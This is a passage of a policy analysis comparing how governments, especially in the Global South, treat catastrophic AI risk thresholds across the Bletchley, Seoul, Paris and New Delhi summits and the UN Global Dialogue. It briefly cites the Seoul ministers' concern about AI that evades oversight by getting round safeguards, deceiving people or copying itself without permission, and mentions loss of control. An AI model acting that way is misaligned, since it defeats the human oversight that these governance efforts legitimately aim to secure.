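California and New York already use a lower figure than that. Their laws cover risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). But $1 billion is more than the annual output of São Tomé and Príncipe, the smallest economy in Africa, where Ireri and colleagues would set the threshold at about $40 million. The ransomware attack on Costa Rica caused a national emergency, but at 2.4% of output it would fall below their threshold for that country.

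These figures are meant for researchers who design tests. If governments turned them into a legal limit, a developer selling one model worldwide would have to meet the strictest figure anywhere, unless it withdrew from the smallest markets. If it withdrew from São Tomé, the country would lose access to the model but could still be attacked from abroad by someone using it.

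## What governments said around the India AI Impact Summit

Most scholars who write about AI on behalf of the Global South do not ask for looser limits on frontier AI, but their governments might. Many of those governments met in New Delhi in February 2026 for the India AI Impact Summit, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park and the first in a developing country. The summit's declaration contains nothing about catastrophic risk. Ninety countries have endorsed it, more than three times as many as endorsed the Bletchley declaration.

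Other things changed between 2023 and 2026 besides the number of countries, including the American government, so this is not a clean test of whether wider participation weakens the text. The idea that the text got weaker as more countries joined also fits the totals better than it fits the texts themselves.

### The New Delhi Declaration

The version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) is short, with a preamble, a conclusion and a few sentences on each of seven "chakras", or pillars: human capital, access for social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, "democratizing" AI resources, and economic growth and social good. Nearly all of it is about getting AI to more people and helping them use it.

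The exception is a paragraph headed "Secure and Trusted AI", in which governments recognize the importance of security, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. They add that a deeper understanding of the "potential security aspects" remains important, but do not say what AI should be secure against. The text does not mention cyberattacks, although Costa Rica, the victim of the 2022 ransomware attack, joined it a few days after the summit.

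The declaration does not contain the words "risk", "harm", "safety", "frontier" or "threshold". The organisers had called the relevant working group "Safe and Trusted AI", according to PMINDIA's *PM inaugurates India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), the Indian prime minister's official account of the opening, but the declaration replaced "safe" with "secure". Security usually means protecting a system from people who attack or steal it, while safety also covers harm a system causes when nobody has attacked it. The change therefore left out loss of control, perhaps unintentionally.

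Nothing in the declaration binds anyone. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in it, mostly attached to new initiatives:

- a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, to promote access to basic AI resources
- a Global AI Impact Commons, to help countries copy uses of AI that have worked elsewhere
- a Trusted AI Commons, which collects technical tools, benchmarks and good practices
- a network of institutions that use AI in science
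- a platform for sharing lessons on social empowerment
- principles and playbooks on retraining workers and on energy-efficient infrastructure

Governments only "take note" of most of these, which means they acknowledge them without committing to them. The Trusted AI Commons is the most relevant to catastrophic risk, because a shared collection of benchmarks could include tests of whether a model helps people build biological weapons, though the declaration does not mention such tests.

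Reports give different numbers of endorsers because countries kept joining. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 88 countries and organisations on 21 February and 91 on 24 February, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed* (2026) gives 89 countries and the EU. The foreign ministry's undated list has 92 endorsers (90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency), so it must be later than 24 February.

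The list of endorsers includes the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. A text that all six can accept is unlikely to demand much. Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand and Türkiye each endorsed at least one earlier summit text but are not on this list.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments were much more explicit in 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries and the EU warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and AI that does not follow human intentions. They asked developers to be open about how they measure and control dangerous capabilities, but did not set any thresholds or plan to set them. They also agreed that countries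 could classify risks according to their national circumstances, which let each government decide how strict to be.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced two main texts, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) published together in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*. Leaders of ten rich countries and the EU signed the first. It promotes safety, innovation and inclusivity, supports national AI safety institutes, and notes voluntary commitments by frontier companies, but it names no specific danger.

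Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the second text the next day, and it goes further than any earlier or later one. They accepted a role in identifying thresholds at which the risks from designing, developing and using frontier AI would be severe without safeguards. They described two kinds of capability that could pose such a risk. A model might meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups make or obtain chemical or biological weapons, which is close to the lower of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds. Or it might evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

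The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this plan as the first agreement between countries to develop shared risk thresholds.

The French summit took place nine months later, and its statement contains no such proposals. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the text with a list of 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. Their own commitment on risk was to keep addressing threats to information integrity and to continue work on transparency. Most of the statement is about access, innovation, jobs and the environment.

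| Text | Countries | US | China | Safety hazards named | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | None |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | 10 | Yes | No | None | None |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 | Yes | No | Chemical and biological weapons, AI that evades oversight | Plan to identify them |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 | No | Yes | Threats to information integrity | None |
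| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 | Yes | Yes | None | None |

The EU endorsed all five texts, and New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024. The Paris count is from the first list. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* gives a total of 61 countries and regional blocs.

The New Delhi text dropped the remaining reference to risk, and it doesn't mention human rights or the UN. In Paris, the signatories had mentioned human rights and reaffirmed their commitment to the UN's scientific panel and its global dialogue on AI.

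### The American position

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he told the summit, according to *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He said governance had to be local, and criticized the UN's dialogue for maintaining an atmosphere of fear.

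Kratsios also argued that policy focused on speculative risks protects established companies and isolates developing countries from the AI economy. He gave no example, though earlier in the speech he had criticized the previous administration's AI Diffusion Rule for putting partners such as India in a second tier.

The criticism of the Diffusion Rule is fair as a complaint about limits on who may buy chips. It has little to do with catastrophic thresholds, since a rule requiring tests of the largest models before release would not have put India in any tier. The Trump administration has since restricted buyers by country too. Its November chip rule covers Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, which had all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration alongside the United States.

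Kratsios also announced programmes to address two barriers he said developing countries face, a shortage of money and a shortage of technical skill. Several American finance agencies and a new World Bank fund would help countries import American chips, data centres and models. A branch of the Peace Corps would send technical volunteers to help countries use them, and a National Champions Initiative would integrate local companies' products into the American systems. He attached no safety conditions to any of these programmes. He in effect told governments that they could have AI, keep their data at home and avoid global rules all at once.

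The United States endorsed the declaration even though it had refused to sign the Paris statement. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a Brookings commentary, suggests that this may show some openness to voluntary cooperation. A simpler explanation is that the declaration required nothing of the United States. It favours voluntary measures led by industry, respects national sovereignty and gives the UN no role, so Kratsios could consistently sign it and reject global governance in the same week.

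His rejection of global governance also does not rule out deals between governments. Three months later, the US Treasury Secretary announced plans for the protocol with China on keeping advanced models from terrorists.

### India, Brazil and the UN

Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the summit that some people see fear in AI and others see fortune, and that India sees fortune. According to PMINDIA, he compared AI to nuclear power, which has shown both destructive and beneficial potential, and said that people must stay in command, as a driver does when a satnav suggests a route. He focused on two harms, deepfakes and dangers to children. He called for global standards, including labels showing whether people or AI produced a piece of content.

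Modi was more definite about openness. He said that some countries and companies treat AI as a strategic asset to develop in secret, but that India believes AI will benefit the world only if developers share it. He argued that open code would let millions of young people make AI better and safer. That is often true of ordinary software, where more readers find more bugs and developers can release a fix. It is less reassuring for a model that can help design a pathogen, because nobody can recall the model once it is published. India's stated position therefore points towards looser limits on publishing models, as we would expect given its interest in catching up. Modi did not say how dangerous a model may become before its developer must stop.

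Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, wanted the UN to lead on AI governance. ANBA's *Brazil's Lula calls for UN-led AI governance* reports that he acknowledged China's proposal for an international AI organisation and the Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of the G7, but said that neither could replace the UN's universality. The dangers he listed were hate speech, disinformation, child pornography and the killing of women. *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* (Dias, 2026) reports that he also attacked the handful of companies that take other countries' data without giving a fair return.

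The declaration refers to "multistakeholder" engagement, in which companies take part alongside governments, rather than the multilateralism Lula wanted, in which states negotiate with each other. Dias cites a report that Lula was reluctant to endorse it, though he eventually did. Rafael Zanatta, who directs the Brazilian privacy group Data Privacy Brasil and attended the summit, told Dias that Modi had spent the previous year on an industrial policy closely aligned with American wishes. India had also joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on AI industry supply chains. Brazil had not taken part in the talks.

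India and Brazil disagreed about who should govern AI, but both worried mainly about harms that people already suffer, and both wanted more AI in their own countries. After his speech, Lula met Google's chief executive and discussed attracting data centres to Brazil.

In *UN Secretary-General's Remarks to the India AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony* (2026), António Guterres said that a handful of countries and a few billionaires could not be left to decide the future of AI. He wanted guardrails to preserve human oversight, and hoped the dialogue in Geneva that July would make progress on common safety measures. He also proposed a $3 billion fund to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power. The four largest American AI companies planned to spend that much on infrastructure every day and a half, according to Kratsios's figures.

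The next day Guterres added that human control of AI had to be a technical reality and not a slogan, according to UN News' *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development* (2026). His examples were courts, hospitals and lenders, where he wanted people to oversee decisions and those affected to be able to challenge them. The same principle could describe a rule for frontier models that escape their operators, but those were not among his examples. He also presented science-based governance as a way to speed up solutions, not as a brake.

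In these speeches, neither Modi nor Lula nor Guterres asked for a limit on frontier capability. That fits what Orembo, the African Union's strategy and others had suggested about priorities in the Global South. But their silence is weak evidence of how the Indian and Brazilian governments would respond to a specific threshold, because a head of government speaking to investors and a home audience has little reason to bring up engineered viruses.

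### Frontier risk outside the declaration

Some participants did discuss frontier risk. Yoshua Bengio presented the latest *International AI Safety Report*, in which a panel of experts reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI. According to Brookings, the report discusses thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises to apply specified safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. It also considers how ready institutions are to test and control such systems, including in the Global South. In New Delhi, scientists were thus continuing the work that ministers had assigned themselves in Seoul.

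Civil-society groups, including AI Safety Connect and The Future Society, took part in discussions of safety, governance and testing. Much of the discussion was about how hard testing has become, because new models get nearly everything right on existing benchmarks and can do things the benchmarks never measured. This makes it very hard for a country without its own experts to take any position on thresholds.

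Others wanted the countries outside the AI race to organise. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that many people had hoped the summit would give middle powers a credible way to shape AI and keep its benefits from going mainly to a few American and Chinese companies. Some left with mixed feelings because the week had produced a lot of investment but few binding commitments.

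These hopes show that people concerned about frontier risk see middle powers and developing countries as possible allies, but not that those governments agree. In its account of the safety discussions, Brookings names scientists, think tanks and campaign groups but no developing-country government. The main side event it describes for African and Asian representatives, organised by two Indian think tanks, was about ways to use AI.

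### Whether the wider group weakened the text

The best evidence that broader participation had an effect is that the summits' focus moved from safety to diffusion. Brookings attributes this move to the number of countries that want a share in AI and worry that rules, costs or unsuitable systems will shut them out. If so, inviting more countries changed what the summits discussed. That could loosen limits even if nobody argued for looser ones, because other topics would take up limited time at the summit and space in the declaration.

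But safety was already receiving less emphasis before the summit moved to India. France, a rich country with its own AI industry, used its summit in Paris to announce more than €109 billion of investment commitments. The Paris statement, issued a year before the New Delhi summit, omitted the thresholds promised in Seoul. It had twice as many signatories as the Seoul ministers' statement, so the dilution theory could still explain the omission. However, most of the added signatories were European, and they included Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, which have no obvious reason to be laxer than Indonesia or Rwanda.

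Seoul is a better test, because the two texts are a day apart and the wider group signed the stricter one. The ministers still wrote about weapons, deception and thresholds when India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda joined a group of rich countries. This is not a clean test either, because the ten countries whose leaders signed the short declaration also signed the ministers' statement, and leaders often leave detail to ministers. China, whose agreement would matter most after America's, signed neither. Still, the ministers' statement shows that some developing countries will sign language about catastrophic thresholds.

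Of the 27 countries that signed the Seoul ministers' statement, all but Nigeria and Türkiye went on to endorse the New Delhi Declaration. The Kenyan, Indonesian, British and American governments were therefore among the 25 willing to accept a text about thresholds in 2024 and a text without them in 2026. No government withdrew the Seoul statement. A signature shows what a government will accept, but it is much weaker evidence of what that government would have written.

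The United States had meanwhile changed its position more than any other country. Under President Biden, it signed the Seoul plan to identify thresholds. According to Kratsios, Vice President J.D. Vance tried to turn the conversation at the Paris summit from safety to opportunity. A year later, Kratsios rejected global governance altogether. The Trump administration was not going to sign a text containing a shared threshold, whether 2 countries signed it or 90. A declaration written by the United States and China alone in February 2026 would probably have omitted thresholds too, so by that comparison the other 88 countries did not loosen them.

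In their speeches, India asked for global standards for labelling AI content, Brazil wanted the UN in charge, and Guterres called for common safety measures and $3 billion. The declaration contains none of these, which makes it weaker than what its own host asked for. Kratsios, the only one of the four speakers who wanted less international governance, had the least reason to be disappointed with it. The text seems to have been written to keep the most reluctant important signatory, though any objections China had are not on record.

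The drafting history could settle the matter, but little of it is public. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a draft that the Council's staff sent to European delegations on 10 February, nine days before the leaders gathered. Its security paragraph is identical to the final one, and its list of endorsers is blank, so the countries that signed up during and after the summit had no effect on that wording. But the cover note calls the draft "revised", so governments may have removed something from an earlier version. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether any change concerned risk, or whether Washington, Beijing or a developing country asked for it.

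The effect of the host is also hard to separate from the effect of the group's size, and the same 90 countries might have produced quite a different text if Britain had hosted. Britain and South Korea, which chaired the Seoul summit together, made safety one of its themes. India organised its summit around seven working groups, mostly on uses of AI, and the declaration's pillars match them one for one.

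None of this supports the opposite theory, that non-frontier states are waiting for a chance to impose strict limits. They had something like a chance in Paris, where the United States and Britain did not sign the statement. The 58 countries that signed did not have to keep the text acceptable to the United States, yet they left out the thresholds that many of them had promised nine months earlier. Britain even complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance, according to CSIS. The organisers may have written the text while they still hoped the Americans would sign, but no group of governments is known to have asked for more.

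Switzerland, which will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, signed the Seoul ministers' statement, is rich, and has no frontier developer. If as many countries attend as in New Delhi and the summit's text mentions thresholds again, the number of countries will look much less important than the host and the US government's attitude.

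## What national strategies, UN statements, votes and surveys show

A summit declaration shows what many governments could accept at one meeting. National AI strategies, speeches, UN statements and votes are better evidence of a government's own priorities. On the whole, they suggest that non-frontier states want more AI and more influence over its rules. Few of these texts mention how dangerous an AI system may become before someone must stop it.

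### African strategies and speeches

The most systematic evidence comes from Africa. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, by Osaremen Iluobe and Kisso Selvan, examines 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026, along with AI strategies or policy frameworks from thirteen countries and the African Union. Iluobe and Selvan read each text in full and rated it themselves, because the texts were too few and too mixed for software to sort by topic.

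They rated each strategy on how strongly it presented AI as a driver of development, how prominent ethics, governance and risk were, and how specific its plans were. They also noted whether its tone was enthusiastic, cautious or "instrumental", meaning it treated AI as a tool that needs managing. They sorted the speakers into three groups: development champions, who talk mostly about growth; governance advocates, who put more weight on ethics and regulation; and strategic balancers, who do both.

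All fourteen strategies scored high on development, but their safety scores varied. Of the thirteen countries, two scored high on safety, four medium-high, one medium and six low. The table compares the safety scores of the nine countries, and the African Union, for which there were both strategies and speeches.

| | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches | Type of speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High | Governance advocate |
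| Nigeria | High | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low | Development champion |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
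| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low | Development champion |
| Zambia | Low | Low | Development champion |

Four of the nine countries gave safety less prominence in speeches than in their strategies, and only South Africa gave it more. The gap is widest for Ethiopia. The paper opens with a quotation from its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed: "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies often promise more than a government can soon carry out. The speeches may therefore be a better guide to what a minister would argue for in a negotiation.

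A high safety score does not mean that a government worries about catastrophe. The paper separates "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, biased algorithms, surveillance and cybercrime, from "structural" ones. The structural risks are the concentration of power in a few states or companies, the weakening of democratic oversight, and advanced AI that pursues goals at odds with human welfare. Nearly everything the governments said about risk concerned proximate risks. Nigeria's strategy includes a formal method for assessing and classifying risks, and Kenya's lists data colonialism, job losses and the power of platforms. Iluobe and Selvan found very little anywhere about increasingly capable frontier systems.

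Morocco is the exception, at least in degree. It is the only country with a high safety score in both columns, and the only one whose speeches scored below "high" on development. According to the paper, Morocco has emphasised the risks of advanced AI more than any other African country. But the paper doesn't quote any Moroccan statements, and it says in its conclusion that existing strategies seem to give no attention to structural risks. Morocco may be more cautious about AI in general without having a particular view on thresholds.

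The sample is also small, with thirty-five texts from eleven sources, or about three per source. It includes only occasions on which AI was the main subject. Some material was left out because of language and translation problems, which matters on a continent where many governments work in French, Arabic or Portuguese. The paper reports no check on whether another reader would have given the same scores. Neither of its two risk categories mentions biological weapons, so the study can't reliably show whether an African health or defence ministry worries about engineered viruses.

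Another bias works in the opposite direction, because most African countries have no AI strategy. The governments studied are therefore the continent's most engaged, and Iluobe and Selvan expect the others to pay even less attention to safety.

The reason governments say so little about thresholds matters for the forecast. If countries turn to AI safety only once they have clinics and electricity, their interest should grow with income. The paper accepts part of this explanation, but adds that technology companies influence which problems governments notice. It also gives a more practical reason: a deepfake has an identifiable victim, often a politician, and regulators already have rules that roughly fit it, while loss of control over a frontier model has neither. If that is the main reason, African governments' silence on thresholds looks more like having no position than like wanting a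 lax one. They could then move quite far toward tighter or looser thresholds once someone presented a specific proposal.

### The consultation before Geneva

The UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026 gave governments outside Africa a chance to state their priorities too. More than 1,500 organisations and individuals sent written submissions beforehand, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

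This is probably the most direct evidence that giving more governments a say would shift an agenda away from safety. Tanner and colleagues describe it as a split and ask how international bodies should choose between the two aims.

The consultation form makes the split look less sharp. It appears in Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the submission of a coalition of civil-society groups. Respondents could choose up to four of seven themes:

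- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- capacity-building
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- interoperability, meaning that different countries' rules can work together
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

A government could therefore choose both capacity-building and safety, and many may have done so. ITU does not explain how it turned these choices into a ranking, how many governments replied, or whether rich and poor governments answered differently. The result combines all the governments that replied, and the rich ones may have wanted capacity-building for other countries.

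"Safety" also meant different things to different people, so a campaign group that ranked it first was not necessarily asking for a limit on frontier models. The Global South Alliance chose safety as one of its four themes, but said that for the Global South, trustworthy AI must include democratic oversight, public accountability and protection from harmful uses. When delegates met to discuss the theme, the Universal Postal Union talked about automated customs decisions. The human-rights group WITNESS argued that the most widespread harm was the doubt that deepfakes create about what is real, though people tend to think first of catastrophe.

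### What governments said about safe AI

Speech-recognition software produced the United Nations transcript of that 7 July session, so the transcript is a reliable guide to what delegates argued but not to their exact words.

Costa Rica, which co-chaired the session, argued that the world has enough principles and needs a common way to prove that people follow them. Its minister wanted countries to agree on a few basics before the next dialogue: shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and tests in many languages. Countries could later recognize each other's tests, audits and certificates. The minister also wanted AI agents, which act on a person's behalf, to have verifiable identities and permissions that can be traced and withdrawn.

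None of this sets a threshold, but comparable risk categories would make it much easier to see whose threshold is lower. Recognizing other countries' certificates is riskier. If members had to accept each other's tests, a developer could take its model to the most lenient country, and the effective limit would fall to that country's level.

Pakistan's delegate objected that a small number of states and companies now define safety for everyone else, and called for all countries to develop the rules as equals at the UN. The delegate supported interoperability as long as it did not bind many countries to the rules of a few. The delegate also argued that the ability to test AI is part of safety, because a country cannot trust what it has no means to assess.

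This last argument is a good reply to anyone who treats capacity-building as the opposite of safety, because a government with its own testers could dispute a company's claim that its model falls below a threshold. Almost no government can do that now. It is less clear whether the argument about rules made by a few would tighten or loosen thresholds, since Pakistan could use it to reject an American threshold that was too lax or one that was too strict.

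Bangladesh asked for the strongest regulation of the four, a framework that combines binding legal obligations with ethical standards. It wanted people to stay involved in high-impact decisions and the rules to be based on independent evidence. The harms it named included bias, disinformation, gender-based violence and the abuse of children. It also wanted rules that would spare start-ups in developing countries undue hurdles, though exempting such start-ups would hardly weaken a limit on frontier models.

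South Africa's delegate said AI had developed faster than policy and entered defence and national security since governments wrote the best-known frameworks. The delegate asked for better coordinated and more inclusive governance but did not name a new rule.

Pakistan and Bangladesh asked for a bigger say for developing countries. Only Bangladesh called for binding obligations in general, and none of the four proposed a limit on what frontier models may be able to do. France came closer to proposing one when its delegate said that companies were already withdrawing models as too dangerous for anyone to have, and that governments should work together on independent evaluation before release. Guterres had gone further the day before, calling for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify them, according to the session's other co-chair. IISD lists his four priorities as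 safety, red lines, capacity and transparency.

### Capacity before compliance

Ministers also spoke in a general session that afternoon, and the United Nations published the transcript as *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Indonesia's communications minister said that AI governance must do more than manage risk, and that one set of rules for every country would be neither realistic nor fair. The minister ended with the principle that capacity should come before compliance.

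Indonesia's statement is among the clearest signs of a preference for looser rules in the Geneva statements from developing countries, but it can be read in two ways. The minister may have meant that Indonesian companies and ministries should not have to follow rules before they have the staff to do so, which would not affect frontier developers in California and Hangzhou. Or the minister may have meant that nobody should face strict rules until Indonesia has caught up, which could take decades. The rest of the speech, about cloud access, finance, infrastructure and local languages, fits the first reading better. Indonesia had also signed the Seoul ministers' statement on thresholds two years earlier.

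Bahrain came closest to moving in a stricter direction. With the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, it is leading exploratory work towards a study of a possible global treaty on AI risks. That work is still several steps from a treaty, which might not be strict, and Bahrain's minister also promised to respect national priorities.

Other speakers supported both caution and development. India's minister of state wanted to preserve human oversight and prevent misuse, but said that the Global South could not participate meaningfully in governance until it closed its capacity gaps. Zimbabwe's minister said that governance guarantees trust and does not hinder innovation, and asked for a capacity-building fund and mutual recognition of ethics standards. Chile's minister wanted governance based on knowledge rather than fear. The American representative said that voluntary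 cooperation between government and industry was the only approach to AI security agile enough to work.

The dialogue's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, had to summarise all this. The abstract in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's technology office, lists four areas of emerging agreement:

- AI holds great promise for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
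- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide who benefits, so closing them needs sustained investment.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Thresholds and catastrophic risk are not among these themes. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* covers much the same themes. A summary of what 163 delegations agree on leaves out anything that only some of them raised, so the omission shows that frontier limits were not a shared priority, but not that governments opposed them.

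Tanner and colleagues summarised a discussion held two weeks after the meeting. Some participants called the meeting the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to influence the direction of AI governance, and others found it abstract. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session. Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair it, according to the United Nations.

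### The South Centre's requests

A shared position of developing countries would be worth more than a few speeches. The nearest equivalent in Geneva is South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South, and makes seven requests:

1. Treat the data that AI companies train on as a sovereign resource, so that developing countries control its use and share in the gains.
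2. Expand finance for AI infrastructure, including through the proposed Global Fund for AI.
3. Strengthen partnerships for building capacity, including between developing countries.
4. Make knowledge-sharing and technology transfer mandatory.
5. Promote open-source AI.
6. Aim for rules that work together without being uniform, and leave each country room to experiment.
7. Enable developing countries to take a substantive part in setting standards, safety approaches and evaluation frameworks.

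Only the last request, for a place in the discussion, bears directly on catastrophic thresholds, and the South Centre does not say what it would argue for. Mandatory technology transfer and open-source AI would loosen limits on the spread of AI, particularly if they applied to the most capable models. The South Centre does not say in its statement whether they should. Control over national data could slow developers a little by making training data harder to get, although the purpose of that control is to share the profits.

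These requests fit the prediction that poorer states will resist limits on who may obtain AI. They don't support the other half of that prediction, that the same states will press for limits on building AI, because none of the requests would stop or delay a dangerous training run.

### Who asks for red lines

Civil-society groups from the same countries asked for something stricter. The Global South Alliance wanted participants in the dialogue to agree on how to define red lines and carry out moratoria on AI systems that pose unacceptable risks. It based this request on human rights and had in mind uses that endanger rights, democracy or social well-being. In the same submission, it asked the UN to move beyond a narrow focus on "AI safety" and base governance on people's experience more than on hypothetical future risks.

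A rule can be very strict on these grounds without restricting frontier development. For example, a ban on facial recognition in public places would not stop anyone from training a model that can design a virus.

After the meeting, the Alliance and four other coalitions went further in a joint account, Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which asks for prohibitions or moratoria on a list of AI systems and uses. Most of the list concerns surveillance, social scoring, manipulation and lethal force, but the last item is AI that meaningfully increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. That item is close to the lower of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds, although Anthropic's threshold triggers extra safeguards rather than a ban. The coalitions also wanted AI development and use to start from a precautionary approach. According to Global Network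 Initiative's *Governing AI Together*, participants at a side event pressed for red lines and for duties on developers to keep their systems controllable.

These groups do not speak for governments, but their list shows that people concerned mainly with human rights can support a limit on catastrophic misuse, as long as it comes with limits on the harms they see every day.

The best-known demand for such limits is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched at the UN in September 2025. It urges governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it.

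No government was among the signatories listed in July 2026. The form invites only individuals and organisations to sign, so the absence of governments is limited evidence of their positions. Former presidents of Colombia and Peru, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and an adviser to Nigeria's education minister all signed under their own names.

The campaign's organisers suggested that states could endorse a first set of red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and that the Geneva dialogue could define a clear list in July. Neither the New Delhi Declaration nor the four areas of agreement from Geneva contain any red lines. For the end of the year, the organisers hoped for a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by the ministers of willing states, either of which would need governments as sponsors. The campaign might look to Bangladesh, which has called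 for binding obligations, and Bahrain, which has shown interest in a treaty, although neither has asked for a red line on frontier capabilities.

The organisers report more success in private. They have met diplomats from over twenty countries and held workshops with representatives of Brazil, India and Singapore, among others. The same six dangers came up at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and threats to children. People who accept an invitation to a workshop on red lines are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the workshops are weak evidence of how their governments would vote. But they suggest that officials from these countries can discuss engineered weapons and loss of control when somebody raises the subject.

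The campaign describes red lines in general as the lowest common denominator on which states can agree, but does not endorse any particular red line. A wide group of states might therefore adopt limits that are absolute but cover very few systems.

### Votes on autonomous weapons

A government risks nothing by making a speech, and usually nothing by voting in the General Assembly, but a vote at least forces it to choose. The Assembly has not voted on a limit for frontier AI, though it has voted several times on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person making the decision. The table gives the results in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state.

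| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The full Assembly then adopted the two resolutions by 166 votes to 3 and 164 votes to 6. They call for further talks and encourage states to work towards an agreement, but neither restricts any weapon.

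Most of the states in these majorities have no advanced autonomous weapons, so they had little to lose from a limit, and they would be safer if their neighbours accepted one. By the same reasoning, non-frontier states should support a cap on AI training. India's vote against the first resolution on the subject in 2023 is also consistent with this reasoning, since India has a large arms industry and tense borders with Pakistan and China.

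What a country stood to lose explains the American votes less well. The United States was developing autonomous weapons both when it voted yes in 2024 and when it voted no in 2025, so a change of government better explains the switch. Many rich countries with modern arms industries also voted yes, so the majority was not made up only of states without the technology.

The comparison with frontier AI is imperfect, mainly because a country that gives up autonomous weapons loses only a weapon, while one that supports a limit on frontier AI might also delay the new medicines, cheaper software and better schools that these governments asked for in Geneva. The value of autonomous weapons also depends largely on an enemy not having them, whereas Kenya can gain from a better medical model even if everyone else has it.

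People also understand the danger of autonomous weapons more easily. Drones already kill people in wars that diplomats follow every day, and campaigners have worked on the issue at the UN for more than a decade. Guterres drew on that familiarity when he warned about "killer robots" in Geneva, as Johnson reported in *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. But military uses of AI lie outside the dialogue's mandate, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. Disarmament diplomats cast the votes on weapons, while the ministers who came to Geneva mostly run telecommunications or digital development, so the same government could send a cautious delegate to one meeting and an enthusiastic one to the other.

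The votes are therefore decent evidence that states without a technology will support talks on limiting it when they would give up little. They are much weaker evidence that states would support a demanding limit such as a training cap, and somewhat better evidence that they would support a ban on releasing models that help build biological weapons, since most countries would give up almost nothing. But the United States and Russia are opposed, so even a binding text would leave two of the most important military powers free to continue.

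### What the public thinks

Governments also respond to voters, at least in some countries, and voters in richer regions seem more worried about AI. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 32 countries for its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* and found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Region is a rough substitute for income, since Asia contains some of the world's richest and poorest countries. But a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, which compared economies by level of development, found a similar divide. In emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones.

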